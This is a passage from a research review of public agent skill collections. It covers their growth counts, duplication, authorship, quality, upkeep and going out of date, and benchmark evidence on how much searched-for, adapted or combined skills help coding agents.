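Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in their next snapshot, from that spring. Among the entries they could date, the first day with at least 100 new skills was October 16, 2025, when Anthropic announced the format. The busiest day was April 7, 2026, with 33,692.

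The daily peak may be inflated by the way skills were dated. Most skills sit in repositories, the project folders that people share on GitHub, and the date Li and colleagues had for each skill was the last time anyone updated its repository. An update to one very large repository can therefore put thousands of older skills on a single day. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of about 138,000 skill files, found that repositories this large exist. The largest contributor supplied 17,284 of the files, half the size of the April peak.

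Some of the fiftyfold rise since January may come from a wider second search. But another team's figures also point to fast growth. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry skills.sh alone listed 86,800 skills on March 9, more than twice the January total for all sources.

Growth has slowed in at least one registry since then. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) followed the registry of OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent. Its listings nearly doubled in 91 days, and most of those visible in June had appeared within a two-month period. By the end of the study, monthly additions had fallen from their spring peak. Work on OpenClaw's own code was falling too, so the slowdown may be specific to this one fashionable product.

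In the largest count, from July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories. It is hard to tell how much of the difference from the spring figure is growth, because the two teams counted different things.

### Why the counts differ

Copies account for much of the disagreement. Destefanis and colleagues grouped identical files and found 1,877,981 distinct ones, so about half of the files on GitHub duplicate another. Installing a skill copies its folder into a project, and a developer who then shares the project on GitHub shares the skill again. Authors also publish the same skill several times because agents look for skills in different places. Yin and colleagues found 54 folder locations across 75 coding agents, and the payments company Stripe publishes the same six skills once for each of several agents.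 Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, found more than 5,000 skills named "skill-creator", the name of Anthropic's skill for writing skills. Matching identical files misses copies in which someone changed a single word, so the true share of duplicates is higher.

The figure of two million counts a skill twice if it is on both GitHub and a marketplace, because Li and colleagues removed copies only within each source before adding the sources together. Marketplaces supplied 1,773,213 of the entries, and Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplaces mostly point to files on GitHub. Li and colleagues could download only 767,430 of the folders. The rest had no downloadable source, were in deleted or private repositories, or failed to load.

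Holzbauer and colleagues also removed copies across sources. They downloaded about 296,000 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, of which 238,180 were distinct. Another 21,800 skills listed on the marketplaces no longer existed in the linked repositories.

Yin and colleagues used a different method and counted 56,804 skills in July. They included only the 1,133 repositories that registries such as skills.sh index, out of 282,200 that contain skills. They did not remove copies, so the number of distinct skills in those repositories is lower.

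Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the steepest fall in *Inside the Skill Market*, a study of software engineering skills. They searched four marketplaces with 110 keywords, collected 775,790 records, and had 29,416 left after removing repeats within each marketplace. Most of that drop probably doesn't reflect copying, because one skill can turn up under dozens of keywords. The later steps are more informative. About 15% of the skills that passed the relevance test (2,067 of 13,564) belonged to repositories that their owners had deleted.

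| What the number counts | Number | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md files in public GitHub repositories | 3,797,117 | July | Destefanis and colleagues |
| Entries from GitHub, marketplaces and partners, added together | 2,014,000 | Spring | Li and colleagues |
| Distinct SKILL.md files on GitHub | 1,877,981 | July | Destefanis and colleagues |
| Skills left after checks of format, copies and quality | Over 290,000 | By June | Liu and colleagues |
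| Distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub | 238,180 | Spring | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Skill folders in repositories that registries index | 56,804 | July | Yin and colleagues |
| Distinct software engineering skills still available | 11,497 | June | Cao and colleagues |

The useful measure for uplift is the number of distinct skills an agent could load and follow today. Liu and colleagues come closest to estimating it. They started with 1.68 million skills and ended with less than a fifth of them, so the usable stock is probably in the hundreds of thousands. That is still far more than any group of scaffold developers could write.

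### Who writes public skills

Yin and colleagues describe three kinds of publisher. Individuals write skills for their own work and share them. Aggregators re-host large collections of other people's skills. Service providers publish skills for their own products.

A few publishers supply a large share of the skills. In the crawl by Yin and colleagues, the two largest aggregators held 21% of the skills, and the fifteen largest repositories held 51%. Yet 47.0% of the repositories in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* contained exactly one skill. Holzbauer and colleagues traced the skills on skills.sh to 7,950 GitHub accounts, an average of about 16 skills per account. The collection has thousands of authors, but far fewer authors than skills.

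Models write some of the skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* reports that at least 14.4% of the files it examined carry an explicit sign that an AI tool generated them, and many generated files carry no sign. The SkillsBench and OpenSkill results suggest that how useful a generated skill is depends heavily on whether its author gave the model a source to work from. Open publishing also lets in malicious authors, so marketplaces now scan the skills they list.

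Yin and colleagues found 21 large providers with a total of 958 skills of their own, which make up under 2% of the crawl. Amazon's cloud business AWS has 138, Google 92, the error-tracking company Sentry 80 and the search company Elastic 70.

A provider's staff can put information in a skill that outsiders can't get from documentation or trial and error, such as which commands the company plans to retire and which failures come from its own servers. Hugging Face, for instance, knew about its switch from `huggingface-cli` to `hf` before anyone else did. Providers can also update a skill on the day they change the product, and they can design a tool and its instructions together. Cloudflare, for example, publishes a skill called wrangler that teaches agents to use its command-line tool of the same name.

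It is less clear how often providers use this advantage. Yin and colleagues searched 569 provider skills for certain words and found that 79% name the provider's own tools and 60% contain commands to run, but a skill can do both and still repeat the public manual. They also did not test whether agents do better with a provider's skill than with an outsider's. A provider also has a commercial reason to steer agents towards its own product, which may not be the best one for the job.

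### Quality and subject matter

Li and colleagues scored public skills from 0 to 3 on each of completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and the average total was 6.2 out of 12. These scores rate how well a skill is written, but a well-written skill can still tell the agent nothing new. Most of the marketplace skills that Han and colleagues tested had no detectable effect.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, used a language model to label the parts of 84,200 skills from GitHub. Almost all the skills describe a procedure, but only 35.2% tell the agent how to check its result, and only 49.6% tell it what to do if a step fails. Cao and colleagues found verification instructions in 73.7% of the software skills they studied. The difference in subject may explain some of the gap, since software comes with tests that an author can tell the agent to run. The two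 teams also defined verification differently.

Quality does not seem to improve as the collection grows. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) looked for "skill smells", meaning departures from recommended practice that could hinder an agent, and found that most kinds became more common over time.

Authors also don't concentrate on the subjects where skills have helped most. In the marketplace categories that Li and colleagues collected, tools have 22.4% of the entries, business 17.0% and software development 14.3%. Research, lifestyle, databases and blockchain together have 6.9%, although natural science had the largest gains in SkillsBench. Within software engineering, Cao and colleagues found that 65.4% of skills are for writing, testing and reviewing code, while 2.2% are for working out what the software should do. They suggest that skills are easier to write where procedures are standard and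 results are easy to check. Models have probably had the most practice on such tasks too.

More authors widen the range of skills. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) compares the English and Chinese skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry. The English ones mostly cover technical functions, such as connecting to other software and automating a browser. The Chinese ones more often serve a particular use, such as making videos, running social media accounts or following financial markets.

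### Do published skills keep improving?

A collection can grow by adding entries or by improving existing ones. Huang and colleagues studied the second kind of growth through 750,898 commits, the saved changes that GitHub records for each file.

Among the skills with a long enough history to analyse, 58.5% had fewer than five changes and 4% had more than 20. Of the frequently changed skills, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or other project material. Such skills describe a particular piece of software, so their authors have to revise them whenever the software changes. Changes also came in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one.

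These figures make maintenance look more common than it is, because Huang and colleagues kept only skills with more than three commits. They began with 296,051 candidate files and analysed 84,200. Over a third of the skills they collected had a single commit, so nobody had changed them since they appeared. The 4% of analysed skills that changed frequently make up about 1% of all the candidates. However, the data end on April 23, 2026, when the format was six months old and many skills were only weeks old, so some authors may have updated their skills since.

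The pattern is similar on ClawHub, which numbers the versions of its skills. Cao and colleagues found that most of the software skills there had stopped at their first version. One had reached 72 versions, but some of the long histories were repeated releases with no real change.

When authors return to a skill, they mostly add to it. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at 5,628 skills with more than ten commits in fairly popular repositories. About half of the changes improved a skill that already worked, for instance by filling in a missing step, and only 2.4% reorganised the content. A language model assigned these labels and agreed with human judges a little over 80% of the time. Gao, Lulla and colleagues (2026) also found in *From Registry to Repository* that authors change domain knowledge mainly by adding to it. Much of the other upkeep they saw was adapting instructions written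 for Claude to work with agents such as Codex, which keeps a skill usable but teaches the agent nothing new.

### Skills that go out of date

A skill can also get worse without being edited. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied skills that explain how to use a particular software project, using 105 official releases from 57 projects, most of them AI software. For each release, two models each wrote a set of skills for the previous version, and an expert picked the better set and corrected it. The team then checked every line against the changes in the new release.

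Each of the 105 releases made some lines in the skills outdated, with a median of 92 lines and a range of 5 to 375. An agent that loads such a skill gets no warning, because the old instructions read as well as they did before.

Duan and colleagues then asked six agents to repair the skills, giving them the full list of changes in the software. If G is the set of outdated lines and R is the set of lines that the agent removed or rewrote, the score is

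F1 = 2 × |G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

An agent scores 100% only if it changes every outdated line and no others. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed the most outdated lines, about three-quarters of them, but 44% of the lines it changed were not on the list of outdated lines. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to fix raised the average score only from 32.8% to 45.0%.

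These numbers do not measure how often skills go out of date, because Duan and colleagues picked releases that were likely to affect the skills. The score also counts a harmless rewording as an error, and stronger models have come out since. The team also did not measure how much an outdated skill hurts an agent's performance.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the damage would be worst when an agent can't check a skill against its source. GPT-5.4 did one task for each of ten projects, and graders marked the results out of 10. It averaged 5.88 with no help, 8.68 with the skills, 8.64 with the project's source code and 9.01 with both. The skills took about 52,000 tokens per task and the source code about 273,000. Here the skills were a shorter summary of code the agent could read for itself, so it could check an old skill against that code. It couldn't do this if the skill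 described a company's private procedure or a closed-source service.

### How scaffolds grow

Scaffolds, like skill collections, can be open, keep growing and have many authors, so these traits alone do not distinguish the two. OpenHands and Gemini CLI are open source, so outsiders can read the code, propose changes and start their own versions. Alibaba's Qwen Code is one such version, and the releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested did not significantly raise the share of tasks solved. Frequent changes therefore do not prove that capability is rising, for scaffolds or for skills.

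Contributing a skill usually takes less work than changing a scaffold. A scaffold change has to work with the rest of the program and satisfy the people who maintain it, while 59.9% of the skills that Li and colleagues could download consist of a single file. Publishing a skill still nearly always means keeping a repository on GitHub, however. Yin and colleagues argue that this keeps authorship technical even though the content is plain text, and they offer a website where people can write skills without a repository.

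A scaffold also has a central release. Its maintainers decide what goes in, and everyone who updates gets the result, including harmful changes like those in Qwen Code. A skill's author can publish without anyone's approval, but the skill affects only the people who install it. Its benefits and harms therefore spread more slowly, and a thousand new skills may leave most users' agents unchanged.

Changes to a scaffold are made to the same program and can break each other, so somebody has to fit them together. A skill about river gauges and a skill about tax forms don't affect each other unless an agent loads both, so thousands of strangers can add skills in the same week without coordinating. This also leads to the copies and dead links, since nobody is responsible for the collection as a whole.

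### What another skill is worth

A small model with invented numbers shows why growth can help and why the help shrinks. Suppose that each distinct skill for some task would raise the pass rate by between 0 and 20 points, with every value in that range equally likely. Suppose also that the agent always loads the best one. With n skills to choose from, the expected lift is

20 × n / (n + 1)

| Distinct skills for the task | Expected lift of the best one | Part added by the latest skill |
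|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 13.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 | 16.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 18.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 19.8 points | 0.002 points |

The first skill provides half of the possible gain, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. Copies add nothing, so ten entries that include five copies add 16.7 points, the same as five distinct entries. If this is right, another skill for debugging code hardly matters, while the first skill for an obscure scientific instrument matters a lot.

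Returns diminish more slowly if useful know-how is rare. Suppose instead that only one skill in a thousand contains the decisive detail, which adds 60 points, and that the others add nothing. The chance that at least one of n skills has it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% with 10 skills, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 skills then raises the expected gain more than ninefold, and diminishing returns set in only with many hundreds of skills. The flood count, where the pass rate rose by 67 points, shows that a single detail can add that much. Nobody knows how rare such details are in public collections. The number of copies and the concentration in software suggest that much of the recent growth fits the first version of the model.

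The first formula would also apply to a user choosing the best of several scaffolds. But people usually pick one scaffold for all their work, while an agent can load a different skill for each task. If one option adds 10 points only on half of the tasks, and another adds 10 only on the other half, using just one of them adds 5 points on average, while switching between them adds 10. This switching is how a collection benefits from having many authors who each cover a narrow area.

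The model overstates the benefit of large collections because its agent always finds the best skill and never loads a bad one. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) warns that redundant or badly matched skills add overhead and sometimes cause errors, so a larger collection is not always more useful.

Skills also go out of date. If authors add a number *a* of new skills for some kind of task each month, and a fraction *d* of the working ones go out of date each month without being repaired, the number that still work settles at *a/d*. With 10 additions a month and a fifth going out of date, it levels off at 50, while the registry's displayed total keeps growing. If additions slow down, as they did on OpenClaw's registry, the number of working skills falls even though the displayed total does not.

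## How much of a public collection's benefit reaches a given task?

The calculation of what another skill is worth had an agent that always loads the best skill available. Real agents often load a worse one, or none. For a public skill to help with a task, somebody must have published a relevant one, the agent's search must turn it up, the agent must open it, and it must then apply it properly. A simple formula puts these steps together:

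expected uplift = E × F × O × A × L − H

E is the share of a user's tasks for which the collection holds a relevant skill. F is the chance that the agent finds that skill, O is the chance that it opens the skill once found, and A is the chance that it applies the skill well once opened. L is the lift, in points, from applying a relevant skill well. H is the average loss across all tasks from irrelevant, outdated or badly matched skills.

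Because the chances multiply, moderate failure rates at each step cause a large overall loss. If all four chances are 80%, their product is 41%, and a lift of 20 points shrinks to about 8 before subtracting H. If all four are 60%, less than 3 points remain. The formula treats L as the same for every task, which probably overstates the uplift. The true uplift is lower if the skills that help most cover obscure subjects and are therefore hard to find.

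### Taking the help away one step at a time

No experiment has measured all of these terms together. Liu, Ji and colleagues came closest in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026). They gathered 34,198 public skills with permissive licences and removed the duplicates. Then they ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times per task in each condition. Each task comes with its own curated skills, and each successive condition gave the agent a little less help.

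| What the agent gets | What it must do for itself | Pass rate | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills and an order to load them all | Apply them | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| Curated skills | Decide which to open | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| Curated skills among similar-looking ones, five in all | Tell them apart | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| A search tool for the whole collection, curated skills included | Search | 40.1% | 4.7 |
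| The same search tool, with the curated skills removed | Make do with general-purpose skills | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | Everything | 35.4% | – |

Ordering the agent to load everything sets E, F and O to 1, so the 20.0-point gain already reflects any failures in applying the skills. When the agent has to search, it keeps about a quarter of that gain even if the right skills are in the collection, and 15% if they are not. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a single step, such as the fall from 43.5% to 40.1%, could be chance. The fall over the whole sequence is far too large to be explained by chance.

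In the same experiment, two other models, each in a different scaffold, declined less steadily. Kimi K2.5 scored 38.5% when told to load the skills and 38.9% when it could choose which to open. It fell to 33.5% when it had to search for them and to 19.8% without the curated skills, below its 21.8% with no skills. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 41.2% when told to load the skills to 31.6% when it could choose, rose slightly when Liu and colleagues added similar-looking skills, and ended at 19.7% without the curated skills, against 20.5% with none. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, while stronger ones can ignore them. Kimi's loss of 2.0 points, Qwen's loss of 0.8 and Opus 4.6's remaining gain of 3.0 are too small to establish that. It is safer to conclude that all three models lost nearly all of the benefit without the curated skills.

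Liu and colleagues point out that the three flood skills together almost spell out the solution to the flood count. Most people's work has no such set of skills, so the row without curated skills is more typical of ordinary users. However, the 34,198 skills are only about an eighth of the stock that passed another team's quality checks by June. A search of the full stock would be more likely to turn up something suitable, but there would also be many more unsuitable skills to sort through.

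### Where each step fails

The chance that a relevant skill exists varies by subject. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) compared the number of skills in each category of a marketplace with the average installations per skill, their measure of demand. Software engineering had many skills but few installations per skill. Content creation and information retrieval had few skills relative to demand. They attribute the shortage in information retrieval to cost, since these skills depend on outside websites and databases whose interfaces keep changing. Their data are from February 2026, before most of the growth in public skills, and skill authors may have filled some of these gaps since.

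Gaps can appear in everyday work too. *Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a request for a Python script that reads sales records from Excel, adds them up by month, draws a bar chart and explains how to run it. Typing the whole request into ClawHub's search returned nothing, because the search matches exact words. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then searched three times and recommended 11 skills. Several of these did the same job, and one was described in its own text as not for standalone scripts. The paper's proposed system splits a request into requirements and looks for a small set of skills that covers them all. It found 24 candidates in four marketplaces and kept three, but two of the seven requirements still had no proper match. This is one example, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the chosen skills improved the script. A current model can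 write such a script unaided, so here the gap probably makes no difference to the user.

Liu and colleagues measured the finding step by recall at 5, the share of a task's curated skills that appear among the first five results. A single search using the task description reached 47.0%. When the agent could write its own queries, read the results and search again, recall rose to 63.1%. The best version, which also searched the full text of the skills, reached 65.5%, so about a third of the curated skills were still missing from the top five. Lengthening the list to ten raised recall only to 68.3%, so most of the missing skills were not in the next five results either. The problem is smaller in a private library, but it remains. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) describes a working collection of 690 skills for five departments, where finding the right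 skill is still unsolved and a map of the links between related skills brought no improvement.

Recall counts only the curated skill as correct, so it makes search look worse than it is. In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the search experiment on the same collection with Qwen3.5-397B in the OpenHands scaffold, and scored each run by the share of the task's checks it passed. The average was 0.352 without skills and 0.420 with plain keyword search, which had found few curated skills in the earlier study. A more elaborate method, in which the model explores the results and rewrites them for the task, reached 0.442 at a total cost of $51.30. A keyword-free search that ranks candidates with a small separate model reached the same score for $27.54, close to the $27.41 cost of running without skills. Agents apparently get help from skills other than the curated ones. Jiang and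 colleagues saw the same when they enlarged the pool from 5 to 100 skills. The share of opened skills that were curated fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while task success stayed about level. But Yang and colleagues ran each task only once per method, and their default search scored 0.409 in the main comparison and 0.360 in a side experiment on what looks like the same set-up, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

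Search engines rank skills by how closely they match the topic, but a skill on the right topic can still leave out the hard part of the task. Cheng and colleagues describe a task that required converting laboratory results to common units, which was difficult because the records did not say which units the values were in. The top-ranked public skill converts medical units, but only when the agent already knows the original unit. The second-ranked skill covers the hard part because it contains reference ranges that show when a value is in the wrong unit.

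The researchers tried to correct for this by having a model break each task into basic operations and score each candidate skill by how many it supports. Choosing the highest-scoring skill instead of the most relevant one raised the pass rate by 4.35 points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 5.80 for Qwen3.5-27B. With 23 tasks and three attempts at each, those gains are three or four extra successes out of 69. The researchers devised the method after seeing results on the same tasks, so it needs testing on new ones. If it holds up, the result is encouraging because the public skills it chose came within 3 points of the benchmark's own skills for GPT-5.5 and equalled or beat them for the other two models.

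Even when agents have relevant skills available, they often don't open them. When Opus 4.6 had only the curated skills, it opened at least one in 62% of runs and all of them in 49%. When similar-looking skills were added, it opened all the curated ones in 31% of runs. When it searched a collection without the curated skills, it opened any skill in only 16%. Leaving some of these unopened was reasonable, since most of the skills it found were of little use. The agent also has to decide whether to open a skill from only its name and a short description.

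Opening a skill does not ensure that it helps. Kimi K2.5 opened skills in 86% of its runs with the curated set, far more often than Opus 4.6, but gained only about a point more. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which tested mathematical and scientific reasoning, reports that Kimi in one scaffold opened a mathematics skill on every attempt at a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell. Loading a library of skills raised average accuracy in two of the study's 16 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues judged that the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10% of their runs with skills.

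### Adapting skills to the task

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before the real attempt, an agent reads everything the search has found, tries the task with it, and notes which parts were helpful and which were misleading. It then writes new skills for that task, combining the useful parts with what it learned. It has no access to the benchmark's checks, so it must judge its own practice run. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration and programming, for which nobody had prepared skills.

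To see why the results varied, they had another model rate from 1 to 5 how well the found skills covered each task. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Coverage | No skills | Found skills | Found and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, curated skills in the collection | 4.01 | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 3.49 | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
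| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 4.02 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |

When the collection held the right skills, adaptation recovered 8.1 of the 11.1 points that Opus 4.6 had lost by having to search for them, but it added nothing when those skills were missing. The collection happened to suit Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.6 gained 7.8 points in total, Kimi 9.6 and Qwen 4.4. The method failed once, when Kimi's pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 33.5% to 26.7%, probably because the model misjudged which skills had helped. Rewriting skills in advance, without knowledge of the task, took fewer resources but helped little.

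The Terminal-Bench result is the best evidence that an ordinary public collection can improve an agent's work on tasks for which nobody wrote skills. However, the adapted condition includes a practice run at the task and the condition without skills does not, so some of the 7.8 points may come from the extra attempt. The SkillsBench tasks without curated skills offer a partial check. Opus 4.6 had the same practice run there and gained nothing, but Kimi and Qwen gained 3.3 and 1.8 points. A proper control would give an agent a practice run with no skills to consult.

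Li and colleagues' finding that discovery is usually not the bottleneck is about O and A. It doesn't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who measured mostly F and E. In Li and colleagues' runs with curated skills, the scaffold listed the right skills for the agents, so E and F were 1 by design and the agents only had to notice an entry on a short list. They opened at least one of the task's skills 73% of the time on average, with a range from 46% to 99%. GPT-5.5 in Codex did so in 259 of 261 runs and still failed a third of them.

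Even when the list of skills is short, opening one matters for some pairs of model and scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened a skill. The totals imply that it passed about 34% of the other runs, almost exactly its pass rate without any skills. The agent may have opened skills on the easier tasks, so the difference does not prove that opening a skill helped, but it is what one would expect if an unopened skill has no effect.

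The formula fits all three results. SkillsBench shows a large improvement when the right skills are on the list. The 34,198-skill experiment shows how much of that improvement disappears when the agent must find the skills itself, or when they do not exist. Adaptation raises A and O, which multiply the benefit of whatever the search has found, so it does not help when the search finds nothing. Terminal-Bench is largely about software, the subject with the most public skills, which probably explains why E was high there without any preparation.

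### When no skill fits

The last term in the formula, the harm from wrong skills, is easiest to see in a small library. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) wrote 50 skills for finding economic figures on official websites, such as the European Central Bank's exchange rate on a given date. They tested an agent, a web browser run by GPT-5-mini, on 360 such tasks. The library had a skill for the same kind of query for 150 of the tasks, but not for the other 210.

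When the researchers handed the agent the matching skill directly, success on 100 new tasks rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. They then let a search choose five skills for each of the 360 tasks. On tasks with a match, success rose from 44.0% to 48.0%, and on tasks without one it fell from 16.7% to 14.3%. Weighting the two changes by their share of the tasks gives

(150/360) × 4.0 − (210/360) × 2.4 ≈ 0.3 points

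Overall, the library made almost no difference, as the agent solved 102 tasks with it and 101 without it, gaining six and losing five. If these effects held generally, a library would have to cover at least 37% of a user's tasks to do more good than harm. Neither the gain nor the loss is statistically significant by itself, so the 37% is only an illustration. In a related test, giving the agent the single closest skill, with a note saying the skill could be ignored, also lowered success on the unmatched tasks, from 16.7% to 11.4%. In some of these runs, the skill kept the agent on the wrong web page after the agent had stopped making progress.

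Loading all 50 skills into the context was worse, lowering success on the 360 tasks from 28.1% to 11.4%. Stronger models may tolerate this better. Yang and colleagues loaded all 192 SkillsBench skills at once and got the same score as with no skills, but used 59% more tokens.

Quan and Liu conclude that the system should withhold skills when none fits. It would need to check before loading, for example, that the skill covers the same website and type of data. With a perfect check, H would be zero and the library would add 1.7 points instead of 0.3.

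### Several skills at once

Many tasks need more than one piece of know-how. In SkillsBench, pass rates rose by 18.0 points on the 23 tasks with one skill, 19.0 points on the 43 tasks with two or three, and 10.1 points on the 21 tasks with four or more. Li and colleagues suggest that too much material adds overhead or gives conflicting advice. Because the groups contain different tasks, the comparison can't establish that the extra skills caused the smaller gain. But pass rates without skills were about the same in all three groups, so the smaller gain isn't explained by tasks with many skills being harder to begin with.

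*SkillFusion* (2026) created such conflicts on purpose. It measured success on 164 short programming problems with one suitable skill, and then with added instructions that interfered with it. The success rate was 0.823 with the single skill, 0.776 when the skills had competing preferences, 0.758 when they repeated each other, and 0.716 when they contradicted each other. With all three flaws at once, it was 0.631.

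Conflicts can also harm the user without changing the pass rate. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) reports that when a coding agent with one skill got a second, similar one, use of the original skill dropped by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when the added skill was unrelated. The agents completed as many tasks as before, but more often left out things specified only in the original skill. If a company installs a skill to enforce its own conventions, adding a similar skill could therefore make agents ignore those conventions more often without any test failing. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) studies the case where both skill files are in the context and proposes merging them into one.

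Cheng and colleagues found in October 2026 that telling the agent how skills fit together can recover much of the loss from combining them. They ran agents on the 41 SkillsBench tasks that have at least three skills, with the skills held fixed. One group of runs got only a general instruction to use the skills. The others also got a plan that gave the order of use, divided the work into stages with goals, or listed which file each step must produce for the next.

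| Model and scaffold | No skills | Skills, no plan | Order | Stages | Files to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 35.0% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 11.4% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

The most detailed plan raised the gain from the same skills from 7.3 to 13.8 points for GPT-5.5 and from 4.9 to 16.3 for DeepSeek. The plans helped most on the 11 tasks with five or six skills, where scores were 21 to 27 points higher with the most detailed plan than with no plan. One of the 41 tasks was to read dates and totals from photographed receipts and enter them in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed it in every attempt until the plan required it to save the recognised text and the extracted figures as separate files. In one successful run, it found doubtful figures, extracted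 them again from the saved text and rebuilt the spreadsheet.

The researchers wrote these plans by hand after reading each task and its skills, so a plan is also a task-specific hint, and no run received a plan without the skills. The experiment shows how much of a set of skills' benefit can be lost when nobody coordinates them, but not that an agent could write equally good plans for itself.

### Do many narrow gains add up to a broad one?

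E, F and O don't apply to a scaffold, because its error messages and context management are used on every task and nobody has to look for them. Changes to a scaffold can still hurt performance, as some releases of Qwen Code did, but an average gain of 8 points, which METR's year of work on GPT-4 may have produced, is an average over all the tasks tested.

To match the gain from a better scaffold, skills with SkillsBench's average lift of 16.6 points would have to be within the agent's reach on about half of all tasks. That is a demanding condition, because Opus 4.6 kept only 30% of the curated lift (4.7 of 15.8 points) when it had to search a collection that contained every curated skill. If public skills of that quality existed for half of a user's tasks, the broad gain would be about 16.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.5 points, before subtracting any harm on the other half. Adaptation could raise it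 to between 6 and 7 points. In software, where coverage is good, the 7.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench suggests that many narrow gains can already add up to as much as a better scaffold provides. In most other subjects they probably don't yet.

The average matters less to someone whose work is narrow. A hydrologist who counts flood days every week can install the three flood skills once, after which E and F are 1 for that job. The gain on such tasks was 67 points. A public collection thus brings large gains to people who know which skills they need, but little to people who rely on the agent to find them. The first row of the 34,198-skill experiment, which shows a gain of 20 points, is the relevant one for judging what a determined user can do with a released model.

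The software that searches, filters and adapts skills is part of the scaffold. Repeated searching found more of the right skills for Opus 4.6, and adapting skills raised its pass rate when the right ones were in the collection, although neither the model nor the collection had changed. A better scaffold can therefore produce gains from skills that have been public for months, and a model's abilities could jump on the day a scaffold's developers release better search.

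## Do the gains last when the model changes?

A model with fixed weights keeps its gains from a skill or scaffold as long as the tasks stay the same. The same skill or scaffold may help the developer's next model less, not help it at all, or make it perform worse.

Many people who build agents expect later models to absorb their work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts this for components that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed skills and retrieval tricks. Its example is the system Pharos, which dropped several components of another system, Danus. On this view, scaffolds themselves will survive because a stronger model can use a more ambitious scaffold, and any task longer than the context window needs one.

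Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* makes a similar prediction about one kind of skill. "Capability uplift" skills help Claude do something it cannot do alone, or cannot do reliably, and may become less necessary as models improve. "Encoded preference" skills arrange steps Claude can already do into a team's process, such as reviewing a confidentiality agreement against set criteria. Anthropic expects these to last longer, but gives no measurements for either kind.

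### What absorption looks like in the numbers

If a model has absorbed an aid, its pass rate without the aid has risen to match its pass rate with it. The lift alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened, as the table illustrates with invented numbers.

| Model | Without the skill | With the skill | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| New model that absorbed the skill | 60% | 62% | 2 |
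| New model that cannot use the skill | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| New model that improved and still benefits | 50% | 80% | 30 |

A lift of 2 points can mean that the new model no longer needs the skill or that the skill no longer works. Telling which requires the pass rates with and without the skill.

On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.8 gained less from the skills than Opus 4.7 did. This is consistent with newer models slowly absorbing what the skills provide, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

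Developers can also cause absorption on purpose. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) started from 3.35 million recorded runs of agents doing real users' work. Only 3.2% of the runs loaded a skill and then continued. From these, they selected the good runs that followed a general-purpose skill, such as a debugging procedure, then deleted the skill and kept the agent's actions. They fine-tuned models to take the same actions with no skill in the context.

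A language model graded the work from 1 to 5 on 348 test cases whose recorded runs had used a skill. Without access to any skill, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 1.00 point higher after fine-tuning. The larger Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.22 points, perhaps because its earlier training had already covered more of the procedures. Each test lasted at most three turns and replayed recorded tool results, so the scores don't measure how often the models would finish a real task.

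### Why a gain of zero is ambiguous

A registry has to identify absorbed skills before it can remove them. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for doing this and tests it on 1,251 public skills and four open-weight models: Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

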